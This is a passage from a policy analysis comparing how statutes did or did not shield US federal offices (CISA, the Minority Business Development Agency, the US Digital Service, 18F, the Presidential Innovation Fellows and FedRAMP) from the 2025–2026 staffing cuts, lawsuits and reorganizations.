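*Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs by August 2026. Those figures imply that the agency had a little over 3,000 employees in January 2025 and a little over 2,000 after the cuts. Many left voluntarily, through buyouts and resignations during a government-wide push to shrink the workforce, and the 2018 act has no provisions that apply to resignations.

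Some of the people who left were hard to replace. Greig names David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warned organizations about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. Stern's contacts made the warnings useful, and a statute that requires an agency to share warnings can't keep someone like him on staff.

Losses in election security have been particularly visible. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of workers who helped keep elections secure, at CISA and elsewhere. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that in October 2026, weeks before congressional elections, officials feared that the administration had compromised CISA.

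The leadership clauses did not keep the top positions filled with permanent officials. In September 2026, about 20 months into the administration, Nick Andersen was running the agency as acting director. *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the head of infrastructure security had left in June for the office of the National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created. The 2018 act requires the agency to have a director but sets no deadline for choosing one. In this respect CISA was not much better off than the AI center at NIST, which had an acting head for much of the same period.

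The administration seems to have decided that some of the cuts went too far. In March 2026 Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people to fill gaps. By September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, and he was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them join, they will replace about a quarter of the people who left. In June, *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reported that lawmakers and outside experts doubted the agency could fully recover.

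At the same time, the White House proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget for fiscal 2027. Clark and Mannix report that this could require 900 more layoffs. Layoffs on that scale would leave CISA with roughly half the staff it had in January 2025, even after the planned hiring.

This is a partial hollowing out. CISA still has its name, its place in the department and a budget in the billions. It also kept enough standing to be given new work under Executive Order 14409, although its cyber mission explains that choice at least as well as its basis in statute does.

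### What Congress did with the budget

Congress's spending laws have done more to slow the cuts than the 2018 act has, but they started late. Congress passed no new detailed budget for the department for fiscal 2025. In March 2025 it extended the 2024 terms through the end of the fiscal year, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains that such a law comes without the usual committee instructions on how to divide the money among programs. CISA's managers therefore had less direction from Congress than usual during the first round of cuts.

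The 2026 law was more specific. It provided about $2.6 billion, with $2.22 billion for operations and $386 million for equipment and construction. It also made a committee table legally binding, so the agency must spend the operations money on the purposes and in the amounts it lists. The $700 million cut the White House proposed for the following year is more than a quarter of the 2026 total.

But the House took up the final text of that law on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. Congress gave the agency a substantial budget after many of its employees had left, and it did not order the department to rehire them.

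The 2026 law includes a check on further staff cuts. The department must notify the appropriations committees 30 days before shifting money in a way that reduces a program's staff by 10 percent or more. This protection is weak because the committees cannot veto the change. The law also measures the reduction against the department's first monthly staffing report under the new law, and much of CISA's staff loss had already happened by then.

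The House Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 repeats the clause about the first staffing report. If each year's law sets a new starting point, an administration could cut a program by 9 percent every year without ever having to send the notice.

Members of Congress who opposed the cuts mostly asked for information. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked whether the cuts had weakened CISA's support for states (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Sen. Warner probes whether cyber agency workforce cuts weakened state support*). In August five House Democrats asked GAO to study the effects, saying that Congress did not know enough about the changes at the agency (Geller, 2026, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*).

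That complaint arose even though the 2018 act contains several reporting requirements. The act required briefings on how the agency coordinated with other departments and a report on its workforce, but most of the deadlines fell within a year of its passage. None of these provisions required a report if a large share of the staff left seven years later.

### The review board and the vulnerability catalogue

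Two other bodies that worked with CISA had less protection in law. The first was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents and published reports on what went wrong. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. Its members were senior federal officials and outside experts who served part-time, and CISA supported their work.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board at once, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. CISA, by comparison, lost about a third of its staff over more than a year. No statute required the board to exist or gave its members fixed terms.

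The contrast with the board makes the 2018 act look somewhat more protective than it was. CISA's employees have civil service protections whether or not a statute establishes their office, and the AI Safety Institute's staff, as federal employees, could have them too. The board's members were part-time appointees, so the department could dismiss them without a reduction in force. Even if a law had required a board, the department could have dismissed the same people and appointed others, or left the seats empty for a long time. To protect the investigation, Congress would have needed to set terms of office, limit the removal of members and perhaps set a deadline for the report.

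The second case is a program called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own identification number. When a company announces a fix, security teams around the world use the number to check whether their systems have the flaw. The nonprofit MITRE runs the catalogue under a contract that CISA funds.

In April 2025, CISA extended that contract about a day before it would have run out. CISA's 2018 statute was in force at the time. It requires the agency to share information and provide technical help but does not mention the catalogue, so if the contract had ended, it would have been difficult to point to a clause that CISA had broken.

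By June 2026, there was a plan to write CISA's role in the program into law through an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It is unclear whether the amendment received a vote. If it passed, its value would depend on whether it required CISA to keep the catalogue running or only allowed it to.

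## The Minority Business Development Agency

The Minority Business Development Agency (MBDA) funds a network of business centers that help minority-owned companies find loans, contracts and export markets. Like the AI Safety Institute, it belongs to the Commerce Department and began without a statute. Congress wrote it into law in November 2021. In the spring of 2025 the department removed all of the agency's employees from their posts, and a federal court ordered it to return them. The department was then led by the same secretary who remade the institute that June.

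At CISA it was hard to name a clause that the staff cuts had broken. At MBDA a judge named several.

### Fifty-two years on an executive order

President Nixon created the agency by executive order in 1969, and eight more presidents kept it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Minority Business Development Agency Established in Statute* (2021) notes that any of those eight could have ended the agency's discretionary work without consulting Congress, and that Congress had for decades considered proposals to codify it.

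In the meantime, Congress appropriated money for the agency, including $73 million for fiscal 2021. These appropriations satisfied section 1347, the one-year limit on agencies that Congress has not approved, so MBDA could operate legally for half a century without an authorizing statute.

### The 2021 act and the Senate-confirmed head

The Minority Business Development Act was part of the infrastructure law that President Biden signed on November 15, 2021. The act set the agency's powers "without regard to" Executive Order 11625, the Nixon order then in force, so a later president could no longer shrink the agency by revoking that order.

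| Feature | What the 2021 act provides |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | Establishes the agency within the Commerce Department |
| Name | Keeps the existing name |
| Duties | Requires grants and technical help for business centers, data collection, research, and outreach in at least five languages |
| Leadership | Requires an under secretary whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms |
| Money | Authorizes $110 million a year for fiscal 2021 through 2025, mostly for business centers |
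| Limits on reorganization | Requires a regional office for each region of the country, plus certain named programs |
| End date | None for the agency; the authorization of money ran out after fiscal 2025 |

Some of these duties are easier to check than CISA's, because anyone can count regional offices or languages.

The act's funding authorization was less useful. It covered five fiscal years, the first of which had already ended when Biden signed the act. For fiscal 2025, Congress appropriated $68.25 million, about 62 percent of the authorized amount.

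The act raised the rank of the agency's head. The agency's summary, *Minority Business Development Act of 2021*, says the law made the agency permanent and "elevated in stature". The Senate confirmed Donald Cravins as the first under secretary in August 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. A confirmation requirement lets the Senate reject a nominee but doesn't force a president to nominate anyone. In the spring of 2025, the agency's acting under secretary, Keith Sonderling, was also the acting director of the Institute of Museum and Library Services.

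Two weeks after Biden signed the act, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the president "no longer has" the authority to end the agency's work alone, which was correct as a matter of law.

Courts can also strike down part of a statute. The act defined a minority business as one owned and run by socially or economically disadvantaged people, and it presumed that members of certain racial and ethnic groups were disadvantaged. In March 2024, in *Nuziard v. Minority Business Development Agency*, a federal district court in Texas held that this presumption violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The court barred the business centers from using race or ethnicity to decide whom to serve. The agency kept its duties and funding, but it lost the presumption that had defined most of its clients.

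### Executive Order 14238 and the statutory minimum

On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14238, "Continuing the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy". It applied to seven bodies, including MBDA, the Institute of Museum and Library Services, the US Interagency Council on Homelessness, and the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, which helps settle labor disputes.

John McConnell, the chief federal district judge in Rhode Island, quoted the order's main instructions in the first of two rulings on it, *Memorandum and Order* (McConnell, May 2025). Each body had to eliminate its "non-statutory components and functions" as far as the law allowed, and cut its statutory work, and the staff who did it, to "the minimum presence and function required by law". Agency heads had seven days to tell the White House budget office which of their components were required by statute.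 The budget office would then reject funding requests that did not fit the order.

Under an order like this, the minimum that the authorizing statute requires becomes the most the agency can do, so vague duties and "may" clauses offer very little protection. An office that Congress has not written into law has no statutory minimum, so the same order would close it.

An official applying the order carefully would list every duty in the agency's statute and estimate the smallest staff that could perform them all. The homelessness council did something like this, and said in its plan that it needed at least 13 employees to meet its statutory duties. A few weeks later, it cut its staff to two at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group.

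The Commerce Department made even deeper cuts at MBDA. On March 21, the day the seven-day reports were due, the agency put nearly all of its 49 employees on paid leave. Five stayed at work according to McConnell's May ruling, or three according to his second ruling, the November *Memorandum and Order* (McConnell, 2025). The department later reassigned those few to jobs outside the agency. On April 9 an employee received a layoff notice saying the department was "abolishing all positions within MBDA".

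| Agency | Employees before the order | Employees still at work by May 2025 | Appropriation for fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minority Business Development Agency | 49 | 0 | $68.25 million |
| Institute of Museum and Library Services | 77 | 12 | $294.8 million |
| Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service | 207 | 15 | $53.7 million |

In April, an official acting in Sonderling's name sent notices ending all of the agency's existing grants, effective April 17. The notices said that the grants no longer matched the agency's priorities and that the executive order required the agency to drop activities that no statute required. But the act says the agency "shall" make awards to business centers. The agency also withdrew its call for applications to run rural business centers. The act created that program and reserved $20 million a year for it.

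A staff of zero is hard to defend as the statutory minimum, because the law requires regional offices and grants, which take at least a few people to run. Trump also weakened the department's position on March 15, the day after signing the order, when he signed a spending law that funded the agency at the previous year's level.

### Rhode Island v. Trump

Twenty-one states sued on April 4, 2025, in the federal district court in Rhode Island. Their complaint covered MBDA, the museum and library institute, and the mediation service, and they added the homelessness council in June. The states had standing to sue because they had lost money and services. Arizona's business center, for example, was going to close and dismiss ten employees and twenty contractors. The University of Hawaii's Maui College expected to lose its entrepreneurship courses and three staff.

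McConnell ruled for the states on May 6 and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, a week later. He went through MBDA's statute and compared its duties with what the agency was still doing:

- The act requires a regional office for each region, and the agency had nobody to staff one.
- It requires grants and technical help for business centers. The agency had ended its grants, stopped inviting applications for new ones and stopped its required communications with the centers. Forty employees had once handled this work.
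- It requires the agency to collect and analyze data on minority businesses. That work had stopped, and the staff who ran the agency's information clearinghouse were on leave.

He also listed the agency's duties to do economic research and to offer outreach in at least five languages, neither of which it could do without employees.

Besides failing to carry out these duties, the department was declining to spend money that Congress had appropriated, without using the procedure in the Impoundment Control Act. It also had not given a reasoned explanation for its actions, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires. McConnell found no sign that anyone had worked out which of MBDA's functions were statutory, or had considered the people who depended on them. He also held that the states would probably succeed in showing that the administration had violated the Constitution by taking over Congress's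 powers to spend money and to create and abolish agencies.

The case then moved slowly through the courts:

1. The federal appeals court for the region, the First Circuit, twice refused to suspend the injunction, on May 27 and September 11, 2025. In the second decision, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Rhode Island v. Trump*, its chief judge wrote that the Supreme Court's unexplained orders in similar cases gave lower courts little guidance. Publishers Weekly (2025), which followed the case because of the libraries, reported that three judges heard the request.
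2. On November 21, 2025, McConnell gave final judgment for the states. He canceled the agencies' actions outright and permanently barred the defendants from carrying out the executive order at the four agencies.
3. Five days later the First Circuit let the government drop its appeal against the preliminary injunction, as Bloomberg Law's *First Circuit Preserves Agency Layoff Freeze as Appeal Dismissed* (2025) reported.
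4. The government appealed against the permanent injunction, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported in January, but then asked to withdraw that appeal as well. The court agreed on April 6, 2026, which ended the states' lawsuit, according to the American Library Association (2026).

The permanent injunction therefore stands, but no appeals court ever gave a final decision on whether McConnell was right.

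### The government's argument

The Justice Department made little effort to show that MBDA could do its statutory work without staff. It mostly contested whether a court could hear the dispute. The July 2025 *Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (Shumate, Bloom and colleagues) argued that the states lacked standing, that there was no final decision to review, and that the judge had no power to order the government to restore grants or employees.

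The government made a serious argument that the states were challenging a loose collection of layoffs, canceled grants and closed services rather than a specific decision. The Supreme Court has held that people can challenge a specific agency decision but cannot ask a judge to supervise how an agency runs a whole program. In 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a similar argument in a case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. McConnell replied that he was bound by First Circuit rulings, not Washington's, and that each agency had adopted a single policy of cutting itself to the minimum. The states might well have lost if they had sued in Washington.

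The government also argued that the states had sued in the wrong forum, because claims about canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims and disputes over federal jobs belong before the boards that Congress set up for them. Five Supreme Court justices had agreed about individual grants that summer, but a different group of five had let district courts review the policies behind such cancellations. McConnell placed the states' case in the second category. He also noted that the government had first told him the states were not challenging specific grant terminations, but later called those terminations the heart of the case.

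The argument most relevant to uncodified offices came from *Lincoln v. Vigil*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. The Indian Health Service had closed a program that treated disabled children, and the Court held that judges could not review that choice. Congress had never expressly authorized the program. It had given the service a lump sum, with no instructions about how to staff or run the program. McConnell found that MBDA, by contrast, had an authorizing statute, its own appropriation and detailed instructions from Congress.

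Before 2021, MBDA would have clearly passed only the funding test. The AI Safety Institute had no statute, so it was in the same position as the children's program on the other two tests.

The government's defense was weakest on the decision to make the cuts. McConnell wrote that by November it no longer contested his findings that the agencies had failed to explain their actions. The states were challenging what the agencies did under the order. Those actions could be illegal even though, as the government could point out, the order told agencies to stay within "applicable law" and the Supreme Court had thought a similar order on layoffs was probably lawful.

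The violation at the homelessness council was the simplest to prove, because its statute requires an executive director and at least five regional coordinators, and the council had two employees. If the 2021 act had set a minimum staff for MBDA, the states would have needed far less evidence about what its remaining employees could do.

### What came back

On May 20, 2025, the government told the court that, to comply, it was bringing back employees from leave and restoring canceled grants in the states that had sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Business centers in the other 29 states apparently had to wait for the November judgment, which canceled the agencies' actions for everyone. The judgment could not undo the interruption to courses and advice.

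On October 10, during a government shutdown, the Commerce Department sent layoff notices to 24 of the reinstated employees. The department cited a lack of funding and said that the employees' functions were "not consistent with the Secretary's priorities". The injunction was still in force, and the states asked McConnell to enforce it.

Before McConnell ruled, Congress passed the spending law of November 12, which ended the shutdown and nullified layoffs that had taken effect during it. The department withdrew the notices, and McConnell dismissed the states' request as moot, with a reminder that "it is never acceptable to violate a court order". As at CISA, a spending law did more to protect these jobs than the agency's own statute.

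The October notices also point to a limit in the final judgment. It bars the defendants from carrying out Executive Order 14238 at MBDA, but it does not set a minimum staff or size for the agency. If a secretary made new cuts for different reasons, explained them properly and left enough people to perform each duty at a low level, the states would probably have to bring a new case, which would be harder to win.

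### The agency's position in late 2026

By December 2026, MBDA still had its statute, its name and a permanent injunction that no one was appealing, but its budget was less secure. A November 12 draft of the Senate's fiscal 2027 spending bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) would give the agency $50 million, about 27 percent less than it received for 2025.

The draft's single sentence on MBDA would provide $50 million for developing minority businesses "as authorized by law". That phrase ties the money to the duties in the 2021 act, but the draft does not set a staffing level or divide the money between grants and salaries. The $50 million would be less than half of the $110 million a year that Congress authorized in 2021. Congress could make a cut of that size without amending the act, and the states could not challenge it as they challenged the department's cuts in 2025.

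## The US Digital Service, 18F and two digital programs that Congress codified

A judge could compare what the Minority Business Development Agency was still doing with the duties listed in its statute. The US Digital Service and 18F, two teams of government software specialists, had no such list when the second Trump administration took office. The administration made the Digital Service the host of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and closed 18F overnight.

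18F belonged to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies. GSA also ran two technology programs that Congress had codified. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program brings technologists into agencies for short terms, and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) clears cloud services for government use. These three and the US Digital Service all date from the Obama administration, and the three at GSA were under the same leadership in 2025, which makes them a closer comparison than most.

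### The Digital Service before 2025

HealthCare.gov, the website for buying health insurance, failed when it launched in October 2013. A small group of engineers repaired it, and in August 2014 the White House created the US Digital Service to send similar people to other struggling projects. According to GAO's *DOGE* (2026), the service was part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and its staff were technology professionals on short-term appointments. The service had 230 people in August 2024.

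Short terms suited engineers who did not want a government career, but they also meant that few employees had long-term job security. A president who wanted a different staff could replace many of them by waiting for their terms to end.

Congress funded the service but never established it in law. At first the money came from a general OMB account for overseeing government technology. In 2021 the American Rescue Plan Act, a pandemic relief law, gave the service $200 million by name. That gave it some protection, but the money was available only until September 30, 2024, less than four months before President Trump's second inauguration. By then the service relied more on payments from the agencies it helped.

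At least one bill, Senator Kamala Harris's Digital Service Act of 2019, would have given the service firmer support by authorizing $50 million a year for it, along with grants for similar teams in state and local government. Neither chamber passed it.

Supporters probably saw little urgency in seeking a statute. The service could already hire, spend money and sign agreements with agencies, and it had survived a change of party when the first Trump administration kept it. Congress usually lets presidents arrange their own offices, and a White House gains little by asking for a law that would limit its choices. The service also had critics. At a House hearing in 2016, trade groups for technology contractors complained about the Digital Service and 18F, which did work their members might otherwise have sold to the government.

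### Executive Order 14158, clause by clause

President Trump signed Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. It covers less than two pages in the Federal Register.

Section 1 of the order establishes DOGE to carry out the president's "DOGE Agenda" by modernizing federal technology and software. The order does not mention layoffs, canceled contracts or agency closures. Trump added most of that work in February, in three more orders on the workforce, regulations and spending.

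Section 3(a) "publicly renamed" the Digital Service as the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS, and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. The service had already been in the Executive Office as part of OMB, so in practice it left OMB and became a separate unit.

Section 3(b) of the order creates an administrator who reports to the White House chief of staff. The order also sets up a second body inside the renamed service, the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization, which has the same administrator and ends on July 4, 2026. The order relies on section 3161 of title 5, which covers temporary organizations that a president or Congress sets up for a particular project. That law allows a temporary organization to last up to three years, hire outside the normal competitive process and accept volunteers. The order says its other provisions do not end when the temporary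 organization does.

Section 3(c) of the order requires each agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four employees within 30 days, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Agency heads choose the members in consultation with the administrator. The teams are part of the agencies, so the agency head keeps the legal power to dismiss staff or cancel a contract, even when the White House suggests it. The order sets no end date for the teams.

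Section 4 starts a software modernization project and directs agency heads to give the service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, software systems, and IT systems". It overrides earlier executive orders that might block this access, as well as any such regulations that the president can amend directly. Privacy laws still applied, because an executive order cannot override a statute.

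Under the standard clauses in Section 5, officials must carry out the order within the law and the available funding, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

The staff who worked under these clauses were hard to trace. GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who held positions in the Executive Office between January 2025 and January 2026, 165 of them at the DOGE Service. The president described Elon Musk as the leader of the effort, but Musk held a White House post and no position in the service. Amy Gleason became acting administrator on February 18, 2025. Before then, a senior adviser named Steve Davis had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organization, according to a service official's deposition.

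### Why an existing office was useful

The Digital Service already had money, a payroll, a way to hire engineers quickly and working relationships with agencies, which a new White House team would otherwise have had to assemble. Its job had been to work on other agencies' computer systems, so its successor could request access to those systems as a continuation of that work.

The president could also change the Digital Service without Congress, because no statute prevented it. Trump renamed it, moved it out of OMB and changed its chain of command in a few sentences. The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, spent more than two years getting Congress to rename the directorate that became CISA.

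The move out of OMB also had a possible advantage for secrecy, because the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, covers OMB but not units of the Executive Office that only advise and assist the president. The administration has argued that the DOGE Service is such a unit and keeps its records under the Presidential Records Act, which delays public access until after a president leaves office.

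If Congress had passed a law establishing the US Digital Service in OMB and listing its duties, Trump could not have changed its legal name or moved it by order, and the engineers working on those duties would have had a stronger claim to continue. But he could still have set up DOGE elsewhere in the Executive Office and told agencies to form the same teams. A president can create a temporary organization from scratch, and DOGE's best-known leader never worked for the renamed service. The law would have protected the Digital Service from DOGE much better than it would have protected the rest of the government.

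### What kind of body is the DOGE Service?

The lack of a statute became an argument in court after Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued for the service's records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to GAO, Gleason told the court in March 2025 that the service "has no independent statutory basis" and takes its structure and authority from the president's order.

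Her point mattered because courts treat a unit of the Executive Office as an agency under the Freedom of Information Act if it has substantial authority independent of the president. The government argues that if no law gives the DOGE Service any authority of its own, it can only be advising the president.

Judge Christopher Cooper had ruled earlier that month that the service was probably an agency. He relied on the order's wording, which says DOGE will "implement" an agenda, and on public accounts of what its staff had done at other agencies. In June 2025 the Supreme Court narrowed the evidence CREW could demand and said that a body's ability to persuade others does not make it an agency.

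The government took a different position under the Economy Act, which lets one agency provide staff or services to another for payment. The DOGE Service relied on that law to place people at other agencies, so the government argued that the service was itself an agency. Unions sued to keep those people out of the Labor Department's systems. Judge John Bates denied their first request on February 7, 2025, because they had not shown standing to sue. He denied a renewed request a week later because he thought the service probably was an agency under the Economy Act. But he called it a "Goldilocks entity" because the government wanted it treated as an agency only when that helped the government's case.

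Another group of states argued that Musk held power the Constitution reserves for Senate-confirmed officers. Judge Tanya Chutkan let that claim go forward in May 2025.

Challengers have had clearer success with laws about data. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports that Judge Denise Cote found in October 2026 that the government's personnel office acted illegally when it gave DOGE access to employee records. The government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal information to modernize the office.

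The courts did not question the president's power to take over the Digital Service in any of these rulings. The plaintiffs relied on laws about records, privacy and appointments because there was no law specific to the Digital Service. Winning any of these cases would have done little to bring back the old service.

### What remains of the Digital Service

The new administration re-interviewed the existing staff soon after taking office. It dismissed about 40 of them in mid-February 2025. Later that month another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services.

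By mid-January 2026, few of the old staff were left. GAO found records of 127 employees with titles such as digital services expert or consultant, only 20 of whom still had their positions. Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026) put the permanent team at about 70 people that month, so most of that team was probably new.

The work changed less than the staff. Nextgov/FCW reported that the permanent team had largely continued the kind of projects the Digital Service used to do, and Gleason cited online passport renewal and veterans' benefits when she invited people to apply. One former engineer said the team might still be working on old Digital Service projects, "but this is a different organization".

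In April 2026 the service had roughly 90 employees and expected to reach 100 soon, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). When asked whether layoffs and contract cuts were still part of the mission, Chase Ausley, one of its three directors, said the service was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". That is close to the purpose of the 2014 office, though the service still had less than half of the 230 employees it had in August 2024.

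Mion (2026) reported in *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* that the temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, and that DOGE's website went offline. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, far short of its original goals. The DOGE Service has no end date, and FedScoop found it still operating in August.

The end date has confused oversight of the part that continues. The Office of Government Ethics told GAO that it did not plan to review the service's ethics program in the next four years, because the temporary organization had ended. The Executive Office did not respond to GAO's requests for interviews, and ten agencies did not give GAO the information it wanted in time.

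The Digital Service survives as an office with the same initials, part of its old mission and a few of its old employees. The next president could restore the old name on the first day in office, or close the service, using the same power Trump used.

### 18F

GSA's leaders created 18F in March 2014 and named it after GSA's address at 18th and F Streets in Washington. Several of its founders had been Presidential Innovation Fellows. Agencies hired 18F to build software or to help them buy it from contractors, and the fees were supposed to cover 18F's costs.

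It did not manage this in its early years. GSA's inspector general reported in 2016 that 18F had lost almost $32 million since its launch. Supporters could answer that 18F saved other agencies far more by steering them away from bad contracts, but such savings are hard to prove and do not appear in 18F's accounts.

The fee system also left 18F without its own annual appropriation. The Impoundment Control Act could not protect it, because Congress had not appropriated any money specifically for 18F that the administration could withhold.

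Musk wrote on social media in early February 2025 that 18F had been "deleted", but it carried on for almost a month. Early on Saturday, March 1, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran GSA's technology division, emailed the staff that GSA was eliminating 18F. He wrote that GSA had identified the team as non-critical and that the decision came from the top levels of the agency and the administration. About 90 people went on leave and lost access to their computers.

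GSA treated the closure as a reduction in force under Executive Order 14210, one of the three orders that expanded DOGE's work in February. GAO notes that this order prioritized cutting offices whose functions no statute or other law required. 18F was such an office. GSA did not have to show that 18F performed badly or that another team would take over its projects.

As civil servants, 18F's employees could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, if they thought GSA had broken the layoff rules. But an employee who wins there gets a job or back pay, and GSA could provide either without rebuilding 18F. At the Minority Business Development Agency, 21 states could point to grants and regional offices that the law required, whereas an agency that had hired 18F could at most complain about an unfinished project.

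Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, and cloud.gov, its hosting platform, grew out of projects that 18F worked on. By 2025 they were separate programs at GSA, and both were still running after 18F closed. Agencies depended on these services every day, but they could put off hiring a team of advisers.

### The Presidential Innovation Fellows

The White House started the fellowship in 2012, and President Obama made it more permanent by executive order in 2015. Congress codified it in the TALENT Act of 2017, which Obama signed on his last day in office. Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican majority leader in the House, sponsored the bill, so the program had support in both parties before it was written into law.

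The act requires the head of GSA to "continue" the program, appoint a director for it, and provide the staff and resources it needs. The director must appoint fellows and help place them in agencies. These duties would make it hard for GSA to close the program by email, as it did with 18F.

The act does not set a number of fellows or authorize an amount of money, so a director with only five fellows would have a good argument that the program was continuing. The act also calls for projects that fit the president's goals, so a new administration can redirect the fellows and still comply with the act.

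GSA does not appear to have formally abolished the program in 2025 or 2026, but how active the program was is much less clear. The administration focused its public recruiting on newer teams. It created the National Design Studio in the White House in the summer of 2025 to improve government websites. In December it launched the US Tech Force, with nearly 30 companies, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. Over 25,000 people had expressed interest by December 23, according to Nextgov/FCW.

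The Tech Force and the fellowship both place technologists from outside government in agencies for a limited time, though the Tech Force mostly seeks people early in their careers and the fellowship has recruited experienced ones. An administration can leave a codified program in place and focus on a new one that it designed itself. Executive Order 14409 similarly gave the most important new AI testing work to agencies other than the center at NIST.

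### FedRAMP

OMB created FedRAMP in 2011 so that federal agencies would not each have to repeat the same security check before storing data with a cloud company. In the traditional process, the company documents its security controls and pays an independent assessor to test them. An agency that wants the service sponsors the company, reviews the results and accepts the remaining risk. FedRAMP then reviews the file, and other agencies can rely on it.

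Approvals at the end of fiscal 2024 took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

Congress codified the program in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act, part of the annual defense bill. The act's wording, as quoted by FedRAMP, is strong: "There is established within the General Services Administration" a program of that name. The act requires the head of GSA to run a standardized, government-wide approach to checking cloud services, and OMB to issue guidance on how the program should work.

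That last duty mattered most. OMB issued its guidance in July 2024, 19 months after the act. According to FedRAMP, the memo "rescinded and replaced FedRAMP in its entirety" and in effect created a new program with the same name. President Biden, who had signed the act, was still in office, and OMB could not be accused of defying Congress because the act required it to write the rules.

Before a replacement was ready, officials closed the board that had approved many of the largest cloud services. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, complained that this left companies "in limbo". Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat who had championed the law, had used the same phrase about the program as a whole two months earlier. Codification did not protect FedRAMP from upheaval in those years, and partly caused it.

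The second overhaul came under Trump. In March 2025, the month GSA closed 18F, FedRAMP launched a process called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. FedRAMP also cleared most of its old backlog. It had planned to approve 50 services through the traditional process in fiscal 2025 but approved 131, more than a third of the number it had approved in its first 13 years.

These are the program's own figures, and part of the improvement came from doing less. FedRAMP says its final reviews stopped trying to eliminate all risk and focused on giving agencies the information to decide for themselves. The team also set aside nearly everything else to work on the backlog. The number of approvals doesn't show whether the faster reviews catch weak security as well as the slower ones did.

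The statute shaped some of this work. To comply with the act, FedRAMP (2026) proposed in January 2026 that cloud companies report what they pay for independent assessments. New guidance on which parts of a company's systems an assessment must cover carries out another of the act's duties. FedRAMP's managers also described the whole overhaul as a way to fulfil the law, which gave them a reason to continue it regardless of which party held the White House.

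Codification did not give FedRAMP enough staff. Extra money from the American Rescue Plan Act ran out, so the program's budget fell as its work grew. It began fiscal 2026 with nearly ten full-time posts open under a federal hiring freeze, and called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk. In January 2026, its director, Pete Waterman, announced a plan to recruit security engineers, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. In July, Representative James Walkinshaw still thought staff shortages could stall the program's progress.

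FedRAMP's statute also has a sunset clause, unlike the fellowship's act and CISA's. MeriTalk reports that the authorization expires at the end of fiscal 2027, which would be September 30, but the act repeals the FedRAMP sections five years after enactment, on December 23, 2027. By July 2026, members of both parties on the House Oversight Committee were working on changes to the program. Walkinshaw wanted Congress to use the renewal to ask whether the program office has the resources to recruit technical staff, and to require the office to consult industry regularly.

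If Congress misses the date, FedRAMP will not necessarily close. It ran for 11 years on an OMB memo and could run on one again. It would then depend on the administration's continued approval, as 18F did.

### Four offices, and what else differed

| Office | Statute in January 2025 | What the administration did | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Digital Service | None | Renamed it, moved it and made it DOGE's host | Operating as the US DOGE Service, with mostly new staff |
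| 18F | None | Abolished it and laid off about 90 people | Gone |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | TALENT Act of 2017 | No formal abolition; put its recruiting effort into newer teams | Required by law, at no set size |
| FedRAMP | FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 | Rebuilt its review process | Operating, short of staff, with a statute that expires in 2027 |

Both uncodified offices lost their identity within six weeks of the inauguration, and neither codified program did. This is consistent with codification protecting agencies, but four cases are very few, and the four also differed in other ways that would predict the same outcome.

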